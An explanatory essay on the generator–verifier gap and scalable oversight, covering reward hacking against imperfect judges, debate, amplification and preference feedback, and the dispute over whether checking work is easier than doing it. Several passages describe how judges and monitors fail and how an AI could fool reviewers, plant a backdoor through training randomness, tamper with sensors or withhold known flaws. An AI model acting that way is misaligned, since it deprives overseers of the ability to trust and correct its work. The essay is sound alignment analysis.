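# How oversight designs depend on the size of the generator–verifier gap

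## What is the generator–verifier gap, and what do oversight schemes use it for?

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard a piece of work is to produce and how hard it is to judge. The generator produces the work, which might be an answer, a program, a plan or a proof. The verifier, or judge, decides whether the work is good. Either can be a person or a model. The gap matters for AI safety because many proposals for supervising very capable AI systems rely on people, or on weaker models, to judge work they could not have produced themselves.

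Sudoku has a wide generator–verifier gap. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a solution only requires reading once along every row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei uses Sudoku as a clear example and contrasts it with tasks that lack this advantage. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

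A ten-year strategy for a company or a ministry is hard to judge, more like the diet than the Sudoku. A reader can check that the budget adds up and that the plan does not contradict itself, but the plan's quality depends on what competitors, voters and prices do over the decade. A judge who could foresee that could probably have written a good strategy too. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) class economic policy among tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither perform nor judge well, except perhaps by waiting years for the results.

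The gap can also be negative. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a question with many acceptable answers is easier to answer, because any one of them will do, but the judge must still distinguish answers that are barely right from answers that are barely wrong. For yes-or-no questions, evaluation is hardly easier than production, because judging whether "yes" is correct more or less requires answering the question. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that evaluation is easier than production for many tasks, but concede this exception. They argue that the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. How generally the assumption holds is disputed.

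Even for a fixed task, the gap depends on who generates and judges. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested each model in both roles. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. With more training the gap usually closed, and it reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts. The paper distinguishes these factual gaps from computational ones, such as Sudoku's, and from aesthetic ones, where people recognise great prose that they could never write and nobody can measure objectively who is right. Most of the work that oversight schemes target is not factual recall, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat the gap as constant.

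### What "easier to judge" can mean

Leike and colleagues did not define "easier". It could refer to labour, effort, the number of insights a task takes, or computational complexity. A different division is more useful for oversight, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) comes close to it by requiring a verifier to be easy to run, sound and robust under optimisation.

The simplest form of the gap is that judging takes less time or money than producing. The gap can also be in accuracy, meaning that the judge's verdicts are right more often than the judge's own attempts at the task would be. For example, someone who would never have found a bug may recognise it at once when looking at the right line. A third form is robustness, meaning that the verdicts stay accurate when training or selection pushes the generator towards whatever the judge approves of.

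A judge can be accurate and take little effort to use, yet still lack robustness. A judge who wrongly approves one bad piece of work in a hundred is excellent on ordinary work. But a procedure that generates thousands of attempts and keeps those with the highest scores will select the bad pieces that the judge wrongly approves. Training a model on the judge's scores has the same effect more gradually. This is usually called reward hacking, where the score rises because of the judge's errors and the work does not improve.

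Reddy and Karmakar reproduced this on a small scale. Each task called for a four-instruction program built from six possible instructions, and a program's true score was the share of eight test cases it got right. One judge ran the programs, and the other was trained on a thousand labelled examples per task to score programs by surface features, such as which instructions are adjacent. The researchers sampled N programs and kept the one the judge scored highest. With the judge that ran the programs, the average true score rose from 0.079 for a single sample to 0.831 for the best of 2,048. With the trained judge, the score it assigned also kept rising, but the true score peaked at around 512 samples and then fell to 0.104.

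Random error would not have done that. The same work includes a simple model in which the judge's score and the true quality both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected true quality of the winner among N candidates is then

E[true quality of the winner] = ρ × E[highest score among N].

A judge with ρ = 0.5 secures half the gain that a perfect judge would, and the gain keeps growing with N. Noise slows improvement without reversing it. For a reversal the errors need a pattern that selection can find, and a judge's average accuracy on ordinary work gives little information about whether such a pattern exists. (Wei's list of what makes a task easy to train on includes speed, scale and low noise, but has no separate entry for robustness.)

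Judged quality can diverge from true quality even when the generator is not deceptive. When Reddy and Karmakar used real language models to judge code, instructing a model to fool the judge did not raise the model's scores. Selecting the solutions the judge scored highest from a bank of honestly written ones was enough to cause the divergence.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between doing a task and judging it. It is distinct from the capability gap, which is how much more able the overseen system is than its overseer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens. How much harder it gets depends on the task.

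Some evidence for keeping the two apart comes from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), which used one language model to detect errors in another's answers. On trivia questions, detection tended to be better when the checking model had a larger capability advantage (a correlation of 0.63). The advantage made no clear difference on a broad multiple-choice exam, where a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one, and there was no significant trend on school mathematics problems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also make this distinction in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rate each model's general ability and, separately, its skill as an overseer in a particular game, because general ability turns into overseeing skill at different rates in different games.

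A toy inequality shows how the two gaps interact. It is an illustration and not an empirical law. Put all ability on one scale, and suppose that a task takes ability *g* to do and ability *v* to judge. A system that is just able to do the task has ability *g*. Its overseer has ability *h* and can judge the work if *h* is at least *v*, which is the same as

*g* − *h* ≤ *g* − *v*.

The overseer can judge the work only if the capability gap is no larger than the generator–verifier gap.

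Suppose *g* is 100 and *v* is 70, so an overseer can judge the work if it is no more than 30 points behind the system. Oversight works with an overseer at 80, which is 20 points behind, but not with one at 60, which is 40 points behind. If *v* rises to 95, the overseer can be at most 5 points behind, so the one at 80 can no longer judge the work, although neither it nor the system has changed. At *v* = 100, the overseer has to be as able as the system, so it can judge only work it could have done itself. If *v* is higher still, as with the diet, even an overseer as able as the system cannot judge the work.

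The same arithmetic shows how far systems can improve before an overseer of fixed ability can no longer judge their work. If judging a task always takes 70 percent of the ability needed to do it, an overseer at 80 can judge systems up to about 114. If it takes 95 percent, the limit is about 84, barely above the overseer's own level. Human overseers' ability is roughly fixed in this way. Leike (2023) observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that systems can take on, but not the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

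Real ability is not a single number, and real judges become less reliable gradually before they fail. The inequality also covers only accuracy. Optimisation is likely to raise *v* gradually, because a growing share of the work that reaches the judge has flaws this judge tends to miss.

Changing what is judged can sometimes widen the gap, because *v* depends on it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a single move by AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. Only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero can assess the move, so the gap is close to zero. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from that move, a novice can count up the score and see who won.

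### Where a judgment enters each scheme

Training needs a signal about what counts as good work. For some tasks an automatic check supplies it, as when the rules of Go determine the winner. For others a person can supply demonstrations of the task done well, which the model learns to imitate. Neither helps with work that no program can check and no overseer can do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Someone has to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run. If that takes as much skill as writing the code, an overseer who could not have written it cannot provide a reliable signal. Human oversight of such work therefore needs a generator–verifier gap, meaning that the whole work, some part of it, or some argument about it must be easier to judge than to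 produce.

This research is commonly called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term, one about making effective use of limited human oversight and a later one about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The schemes differ mainly in what a judge must decide.

Preference feedback relies on the gap the most, because people usually have to judge the whole output without help. They compare two outputs and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the reward model's score is then used to train the system. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that such feedback may become unreliable once models surpass their human supervisors.

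In critique assistance, a model describes flaws in the work, and the judge reads this critique before deciding. The judge now has to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, base their approach on the assumption that this is simpler than the original task, much as confirming a bug is easier than finding one. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, assistants learn from human judgments on easier tasks, then help people judge the next, more capable system, and the process repeats. In their example, a user judges a novel with help from assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. People also have to judge the assistants' help, because the assistants are trained on those judgments.

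In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, an expert splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer these, and the expert combines the results. The next model trains on the combined answer. The expert uses judgment to choose the subquestions and combine their answers, but nobody marks the final answer as good or bad.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who decides which made the better case, and the winner is rewarded. The judge has to follow only the one line of argument that the debaters pursued. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to read it all, but if an opposing model points to a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether they contain a flaw. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that, in the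 debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Unlike the other schemes, weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on labels that reflect a weaker supervisor's judgment and may be wrong, in the hope that the model will do better than the labels. Burns and colleagues contrast this with scalable oversight, which typically exploits some structure in the problem, such as evaluation being easier than generation. In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh describes the two as separate ways to address one problem, either by strengthening the overseer or by improving how the model generalises from a weak one, and recommends combining them.

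These schemes are at very different stages of use. By 2023, preference feedback was already a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT (Burns et al., 2023). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production as of October 2026.

### Three ways of failing

When the gap shrinks, a scheme may degrade gradually. Its verdicts get noisier, training gains less from each one, and the resulting system is somewhat worse than it could have been. Reddy and Karmakar saw something like this under rising selection pressure when they repeated their experiment with a far larger space of about ten billion programs. Under light selection, a shallow judge achieved up to 94 percent of the true score that a perfect judge would have. With 4,096 candidates it achieved only 32 percent, though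 true quality levelled off rather than falling.

Oversight fails outright past some threshold, where the judge's verdicts are no better than guesses or the scheme no longer helps the judge, and more effort of the same kind makes no difference. The toy inequality describes this kind of failure, as does Irving and Askell's suggestion, reported by Shah and colleagues, that debate usefully strengthens only judges who already meet some minimum level of capability. An overseer has a fair chance of noticing the failure, because judges who are guessing tend to disagree when they assess the same work.

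Silent failure, in which the judge's scores stay high or rise while true quality falls, is more dangerous. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from an Atari game. The experimenters froze a reward model and trained a new agent on its scores. Those scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. The experimenters could see this because the game has its own score. A ten-year strategy has no such ground truth for at least ten years, so an overseer with only the judge's scores would mistake the same rising curve for success.

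One partial remedy is to create some ground truth. Leike proposed planting subtle flaws in some real answers and measuring how often judges find them with and without assistance. A judge who misses most of the planted flaws is probably missing others. Finding the planted flaws is weaker evidence that a judge would catch others, because the judge may be picking up traces of the tampering, a problem that came up when Leike presented the idea, and because the flaws that training selects for may not resemble the planted ones.

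## Is checking work generally easier than doing it?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of the plan OpenAI was then following, Jan Leike argues that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Many mathematical puzzles take much longer to solve than to check. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and a sport they couldn't follow would have no audience. Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and if those judgements were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random. Leike cares most about whether this holds for research, because under the plan AI systems would do alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and people would concentrate on evaluating it.

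Leike's evidence on research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94 percent of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the 77 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees may favour the same superficial features. Leike claims only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

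Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed amplification and debate, also appeals to experience in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A commenter on Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* lists more everyday cases: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them even when they could not have written it. The commenter considers such cases relevant to AI because they are so common wherever people want to delegate work.

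### Problems that are easy to check by definition

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people get the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it from problems in NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) states the P versus NP question as whether a problem that can be checked this quickly can also be solved this quickly.

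Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, and Leike counts this as evidence that checking is generally easier than doing. Wentworth replies that it supports a much weaker claim. Because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, the belief implies only that checking is easier than solving among those problems. Even that does not hold for every problem in NP, since some, such as addition, are also easy to solve.

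Wentworth then gives a task for which checking is harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. The standard proof supposes that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it can't be correct for every program.

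This rules out a judge who is right about every program, but not one who is right about many of them. As one commenter pointed out, a program with no loops and no recursive calls always halts, and a judge can see that at a glance. A patient judge can also confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, although running a program can never confirm that it will go on forever.

Another commenter thought that semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes, made a better example. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051. For a judge who sees only 8,051, the obvious way to check whether it is semiprime is to try dividing it by each prime in turn, which fails 22 times before reaching 83. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick but the search becomes hopeless. Leike concedes similar cases in his essay. It is easier to write your own signature than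 to judge whether a squiggle is yours, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted dog picture.

Such examples change what "generate" means, as another commenter complained. In Sudoku, the generator has to solve a puzzle that somebody else set. In the semiprime example, the generator picks the number itself, so it has the answer from the start. If somebody else had picked the number, the problem would be as hard for the generator as for the judge.

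When people ask an AI system for work, the request sets the task, as in Sudoku, but an enormous range of outputs might satisfy it, and the system chooses which one the judge sees. For example, a programmer asked for a secure payment system can stick to techniques they understand well, while the judge has to assess whatever the programmer submits.

### Sending work back and asking for proof

A judge does not have to reach a verdict on everything. One commenter compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile 12 inches tall obviously qualifies. Judging a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops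 if it finds one. The judge can ask for a different program without working out whether this one halts.

This makes the judge's task much easier, because the judge only has to recognise some good work and reject everything else, rather than sort all good work from all bad work. Rejecting good work by mistake wastes effort but does no other harm. The approach assumes that the generator can produce good work which the judge can recognise as good. That is plausible for programs, but every version of a ten-year strategy may be too unclear to accept, and the judge would then have to reject them all.

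The judge can also demand evidence. A commenter argued that Wentworth had misunderstood "verify". In the theory of NP, the word means checking a proof of the solution, and outside mathematics it loosely means checking the reasoning and citations behind the solution. A generator that claims 8,051 is semiprime can supply the factors 83 and 97, and the judge needs only to multiply them and confirm that both are prime. A generator that claims a program halts can explain why each loop must end. If the explanation is too hard to follow, the judge sends back both the program and the explanation. Leike and colleagues proposed much the same remedy for yes-or-no questions.

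Supplying proof is easy in the semiprime case because the generator already has the two factors. The equivalent is less clear for a company strategy or a proposal for aligning AI, where the "proof" is an informal argument that can be convincing but wrong.

Another commenter used proofs to argue that checking can never be harder than generating for a fixed yes-or-no problem, such as deciding whether a number is semiprime.

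1. Take any proof system for the problem that is sound and complete, so that it has proofs of all the true claims and none of the false ones.
2. Let A be a procedure that finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.
3. Define a new proof system in which every proof is blank, and in which checking a claim means running A and accepting if A finds a proof.

Checking in the new system takes no more work than generating a proof in the old one. So if we may choose the proof system,

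cost of checking ≤ cost of generating.

The commenter calls this trivial. The substantial claim is that for some problems, checking is feasible in some proof system, while generating is infeasible in every proof system.

The argument is valid, but it offers little help to an overseer who can't do the task, because its "checker" may be doing the whole task again. In the notation of the earlier toy inequality, it shows that the ability *v* needed to judge is at most the ability *g* needed to do the task, but the overseer's ability *h* still has to be at least *v*. The argument also compares checking with deciding about a number that somebody else has supplied. It doesn't cover a generator that multiplies two primes of its own choosing, because that generator never runs A, so the semiprime example and the proof-system argument can both be right.

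### Work made to look clear

A commenter on Wentworth's side answered that adversarial cases are a bigger problem than borderline ones. Checking whether programs halt is hard because the judge has to be right about every input, including inputs designed to defeat it, such as the program in the impossibility proof. Asking again works if unclear work looks unclear, but an adversary will try to produce work that looks clear and is wrong.

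A judge that accepts only work that looks clearly good stops helping if the generator learns to make bad work look just as good. Suppose the judge receives 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are good. If it accepts 20 percent of the good work and 1 percent of the bad, it accepts 20 good pieces and 9 bad ones, so 69 percent of the accepted work is good. If the generator then learns to get 20 percent of its bad work past the same standard, the judge accepts 20 good pieces and 180 bad ones. Only 10 percent of the accepted work is then good, the same share as before any judging.

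The same commenter doubted the everyday cases, arguing that people tend to delegate work they can easily check, because it is the easiest to outsource and the most likely to be profitable. That would explain why delegation seems to go well. It also weakens Leike's example of sport, since a game that spectators cannot judge never becomes a spectator sport. Engineers also avoid problems that are hard to check. For example, many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to be sure that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format that cannot do much damage.

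The commenter also pointed out that peer review is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under the same penalty either. This is a fair reply, because the comparison only makes sense if generator and judge have to meet the same standard.

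The reply about fraud was that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching the fraud. Whether that is enough depends on what the AI is doing. A modest chance of detection is useful if the same fault recurs many times, because people will eventually find the fault and can train against it. The same chance protects much less against a single irreversible act.

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the difference between showing that work has a flaw and showing that it has none. Someone hiding a vulnerability in a program needs only one place to put it, while a reviewer has to search the whole program. But the reviewer can usually confirm the vulnerability once a second system points it out, and critique assistance relies on this. People who are optimistic about oversight think the comparison that matters is between hiding a flaw and confirming one that has been pointed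 out.

A commenter asked how oversight would ever end if an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. At some point people need to know that no serious problems remain, which they cannot easily check. In complexity theory, the claim "this plan contains no hidden message" resembles problems in co-NP, for which a "no" answer has a short proof and a "yes" answer may have none. Someone can disprove the claim by showing the hidden message, but cannot prove it just by showing the plan. When the AI stops reporting problems, the plan may be sound, or the AI may be too weak to find the remaining problems or unwilling to report them.

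The optimists asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even after someone explains it. One of them had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common. They cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people often cannot follow when one lawyer exposes another's errors. This evidence is weak, because juries may also go wrong if the court explains the criteria badly or if jurors ignore them.

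The optimists had a better answer to the objection that counterexamples would go unnoticed. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and they can work in fields that have a ground truth. If Alice claims that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program. Most alignment proposals have no equivalent test.

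### Refrigerators and other things people buy

Wentworth later made a much broader claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he tries to trace most of his disagreements with Christiano to Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. As counterevidence, Wentworth expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. For example, a desk and screen may hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes much later and its cause is hard to identify.

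Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble. They don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for, so the work will be bad in important ways that they overlook. He thinks delegating recursively, with each helper passing parts of its task to further helpers, would only add to the difficulty.

In the discussion, Wentworth used the refrigerator to argue that most real-world problems are outside NP. To put the choice of refrigerator in NP, he would have to write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his long-term values, and he has no idea how to do that. A mathematical proof from an AI would not help, because he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. Similarly, stating precisely what a contractor's large piece of code should do can take as much work as writing the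 code.

One commenter objected that "outside NP" is the wrong description of a problem like choosing a refrigerator, which is hard because nobody has stated the problem. Some formal problems do seem to be outside NP, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, but they can be stated exactly and are hard because they take so much computation. If the commenter is right, complexity theory gives neither side much support when the work is as loosely specified as a strategy or a research proposal.

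Others objected that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. Christiano's slogan is that verification is easier than generation, which a commenter on the post called "a completely different claim" from "verification is easy". A refrigerator with a hidden defect counts against the slogan only if building a better refrigerator is easier than finding the defect, and for almost everyone it isn't. Another reader said the characterisation was not "accurate at all" but didn't explain why. Christiano's current position is harder to establish because, according to another comment, he stopped discussing AI safety publicly after starting work for the US government.

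Wentworth replied that he was not claiming that all or most important properties are hard to verify. He argued that one such property is enough for AI risk. If people will die unless a system has some property, and they cannot verify that property, then they cannot safely outsource the alignment of that system. An obvious candidate is the property of not deceiving its overseers.

I think both objections to the consumer-goods argument succeed against it as a general claim about checking and doing, but Wentworth's reply survives them.

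### Can people recognise good alignment research?

The practical question is whether people could tell good alignment research from bad if AI systems produced it. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike proposes building a system that helps develop better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. The system would not need to be perfectly aligned or understand much outside its field. In a later essay, Leike adds that people should mistrust its output and discard anything they cannot rigorously evaluate.

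Critics replied that a system trained to write proposals that reviewers like will also learn to write proposals that fool them. One version of this argument is based on counting proposals. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A promising proposal chosen at random would then have only a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. But the same count applies to proposals by human researchers, who are sometimes right because they don't choose at random. The chance of a correct proposal depends on whether the process that produces it is aimed at truth or only at approval, which the count doesn't measure.

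Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. However, readers of human research rely partly on the author's good faith, and they could not rely on an AI system's in the same way. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but their authors have rarely optimised them to hide flaws from reviewers.

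Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, is more pessimistic. Christiano reads him as arguing that people could not verify a sufficiently powerful AI's proposed contributions to alignment research. Christiano considers this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", mainly because of how research and development works in other fields.

Christiano also expects AI systems to become useful for alignment, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, before they become catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky expects systems at the relevant level to be so good at manipulating people that debates between them would be pointless. Christiano replies that developers would train the systems mainly for research and give them tools for it, so their research ability could well outpace their ability to persuade. He also doesn't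 think oversight has to depend on the systems wanting to check each other, because training could select for systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals.

The appeal to other research fields has a weakness. Christiano himself agrees with Yudkowsky that researchers in those fields often choose problems because they are tractable, whereas alignment researchers chose theirs because it is important. If researchers in those fields also prefer problems whose results they can check, their experience will make checking look easier than it is for alignment. Wentworth's side found the same selection effect in everyday delegation.

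In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith takes up Leike's proposal. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the work safely, but that failure is plausible at several points. He hopes to use the kinds of research that are easier to automate safely to help with the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

### What the two sides agree on

The two sides disagree less than the posts' titles suggest. The optimists accept that some things are harder to check than to produce, and Wentworth sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it to work in most cases. One commenter suggested that both sides' central claims are probably true: being right about all inputs is harder than being right about one, and confirming a particular flaw is easier than finding it.

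They also agree that deliberate deception makes checking harder. Leike gives the example of an AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it in the training code. If the code might be malicious, reviewers also can't safely run it to test it. Leike concedes that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

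Christiano shares some of Yudkowsky's concerns, despite his remark about research and development. He agrees that people would probably not be happy for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise any fixed reward function as hard as possible, and is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the AI being trained. He also considers it a serious difficulty that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions may have no consequences people can understand until many years later.

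Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, though Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before then. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Christiano therefore expects that, on some of the most important questions, people will have to rely more on careful reasoning and less on experiments than researchers normally do.

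## When does learning from judgments beat learning from examples?

Whether people could judge AI-written alignment research is still mostly a matter of opinion. But developers have trained models on people's judgments of simpler work for years, and the results show how much those judgments help when they are easy to make. The obvious comparison is with imitation, in which a model learns from examples without anyone judging its work.

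Imitation training needs someone who can do the task, because it makes the model more likely to produce what a demonstrator produced in the same situation. The model may beat an individual demonstrator, for example because random mistakes average out over many examples, but the training doesn't favour work that is better than the demonstrations.

With preference feedback, the model makes the attempts and people only compare them. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then adjusts the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The model can become better at the task than its judges, because they don't need to know how to produce the output they prefer. It can improve until the judges can no longer tell better work from worse, provided it produces such better work during training. In the notation of the earlier toy inequality, demonstrating a task requires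 ability *g*, while judging it requires only *v*.

### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One example was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Few people could work out which forces to apply at each joint, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

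Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to collect more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices made so far.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with the formula

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

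where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If clip 1 leads by one point, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73 percent, and if it leads by three points, 95 percent. The researchers also allowed for people choosing at random 10 percent of the time, since people make some mistakes however clear the difference is.

The robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them, after 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour.

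The method did worse where judging was harder. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game are too confusing to judge. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model gave poor guidance about later play because it had learned only from early, clumsy play. An agent playing Pong under these conditions sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

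### Why does a reward model help at all?

Developers can also train a model directly on preference data, without a reward model, by making the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers call this offline training. In online training, a reward model scores new outputs from the model being trained.

Online training usually works better than offline training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because a reward model learns only from the human comparisons, so it can lose information about people's preferences but not add any. Generating new outputs adds no human judgments either.

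They make the puzzle precise with a theorem. A policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs. Let Π be the set of policies that training could produce, and R the set of reward models it could produce. Each policy π gives every complete output ξ a probability, and the logarithm of that probability can serve as a score:

r_π(ξ) = log π(ξ).

Let R(Π) be the set of all such scores. Suppose that R = R(Π), which means that reward models and policies cover the same functions. Suppose also that training always finds the exact optimum, and that nothing ties the policy to its starting point. Then

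π_offline = argmax over π in Π of { E[r̂(ξ)] + H(π) } = π_online.

Here r̂ is the reward model that best fits the comparisons, E is the average over outputs drawn from π, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when outputs are more varied.

In the proof, both routes fit the same data with the same set of functions, so the best reward model is the log-probability under the best offline policy. Online training then finds the policy that makes each output's probability proportional to exp(r̂(ξ)), which undoes the logarithm and recovers the offline policy. For example, if offline training gives two summaries probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, their rewards are log 0.8 and log 0.2, and online training gives them 80 and 20 percent again.

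The theorem's main condition is close to common practice, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore compared online and offline training using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. They trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the summaries and preferred those from online training. A round of online training also improved a model that had already trained offline on the same comparisons.

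### Simple judges and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Large neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. So when comparisons are limited, training can find a good simple judge more easily than a good complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, while offline training has to search all policies.

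A maze illustrates the difference between learning to judge routes and learning to choose them. To learn to judge routes, a model only needs data showing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall. To learn the best policy directly, it needs data on the best direction in every cell. In a 20-by-20 maze, that means learning the best direction for up to 400 cells, while a judge has to learn only two conditions.

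A second theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, online training with a simple reward model gives the same result as offline training restricted to policies that are best for some simple reward model. Nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction directly, so using a reward model helps even though it adds no information.

If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. The researchers tested this in two ways, first by asking for two-word summaries, which are simpler to produce. A round of online training improved the offline model's win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In ordinary summarisation, online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline training, even with much smaller fractions of the data.

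Another experiment made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. Predicting this score well practically requires knowing the reference summary, and a model with that knowledge could write it out. Online training gave no improvement here, although extra offline training still raised the score slightly. A lack of room for improvement therefore doesn't explain the ROUGE-L result, though it may explain the result for two-word summaries.

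The researchers also tested whether online training won simply because it used more examples. Nearly tripling the number of examples made almost no difference, which suggests that it did not. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

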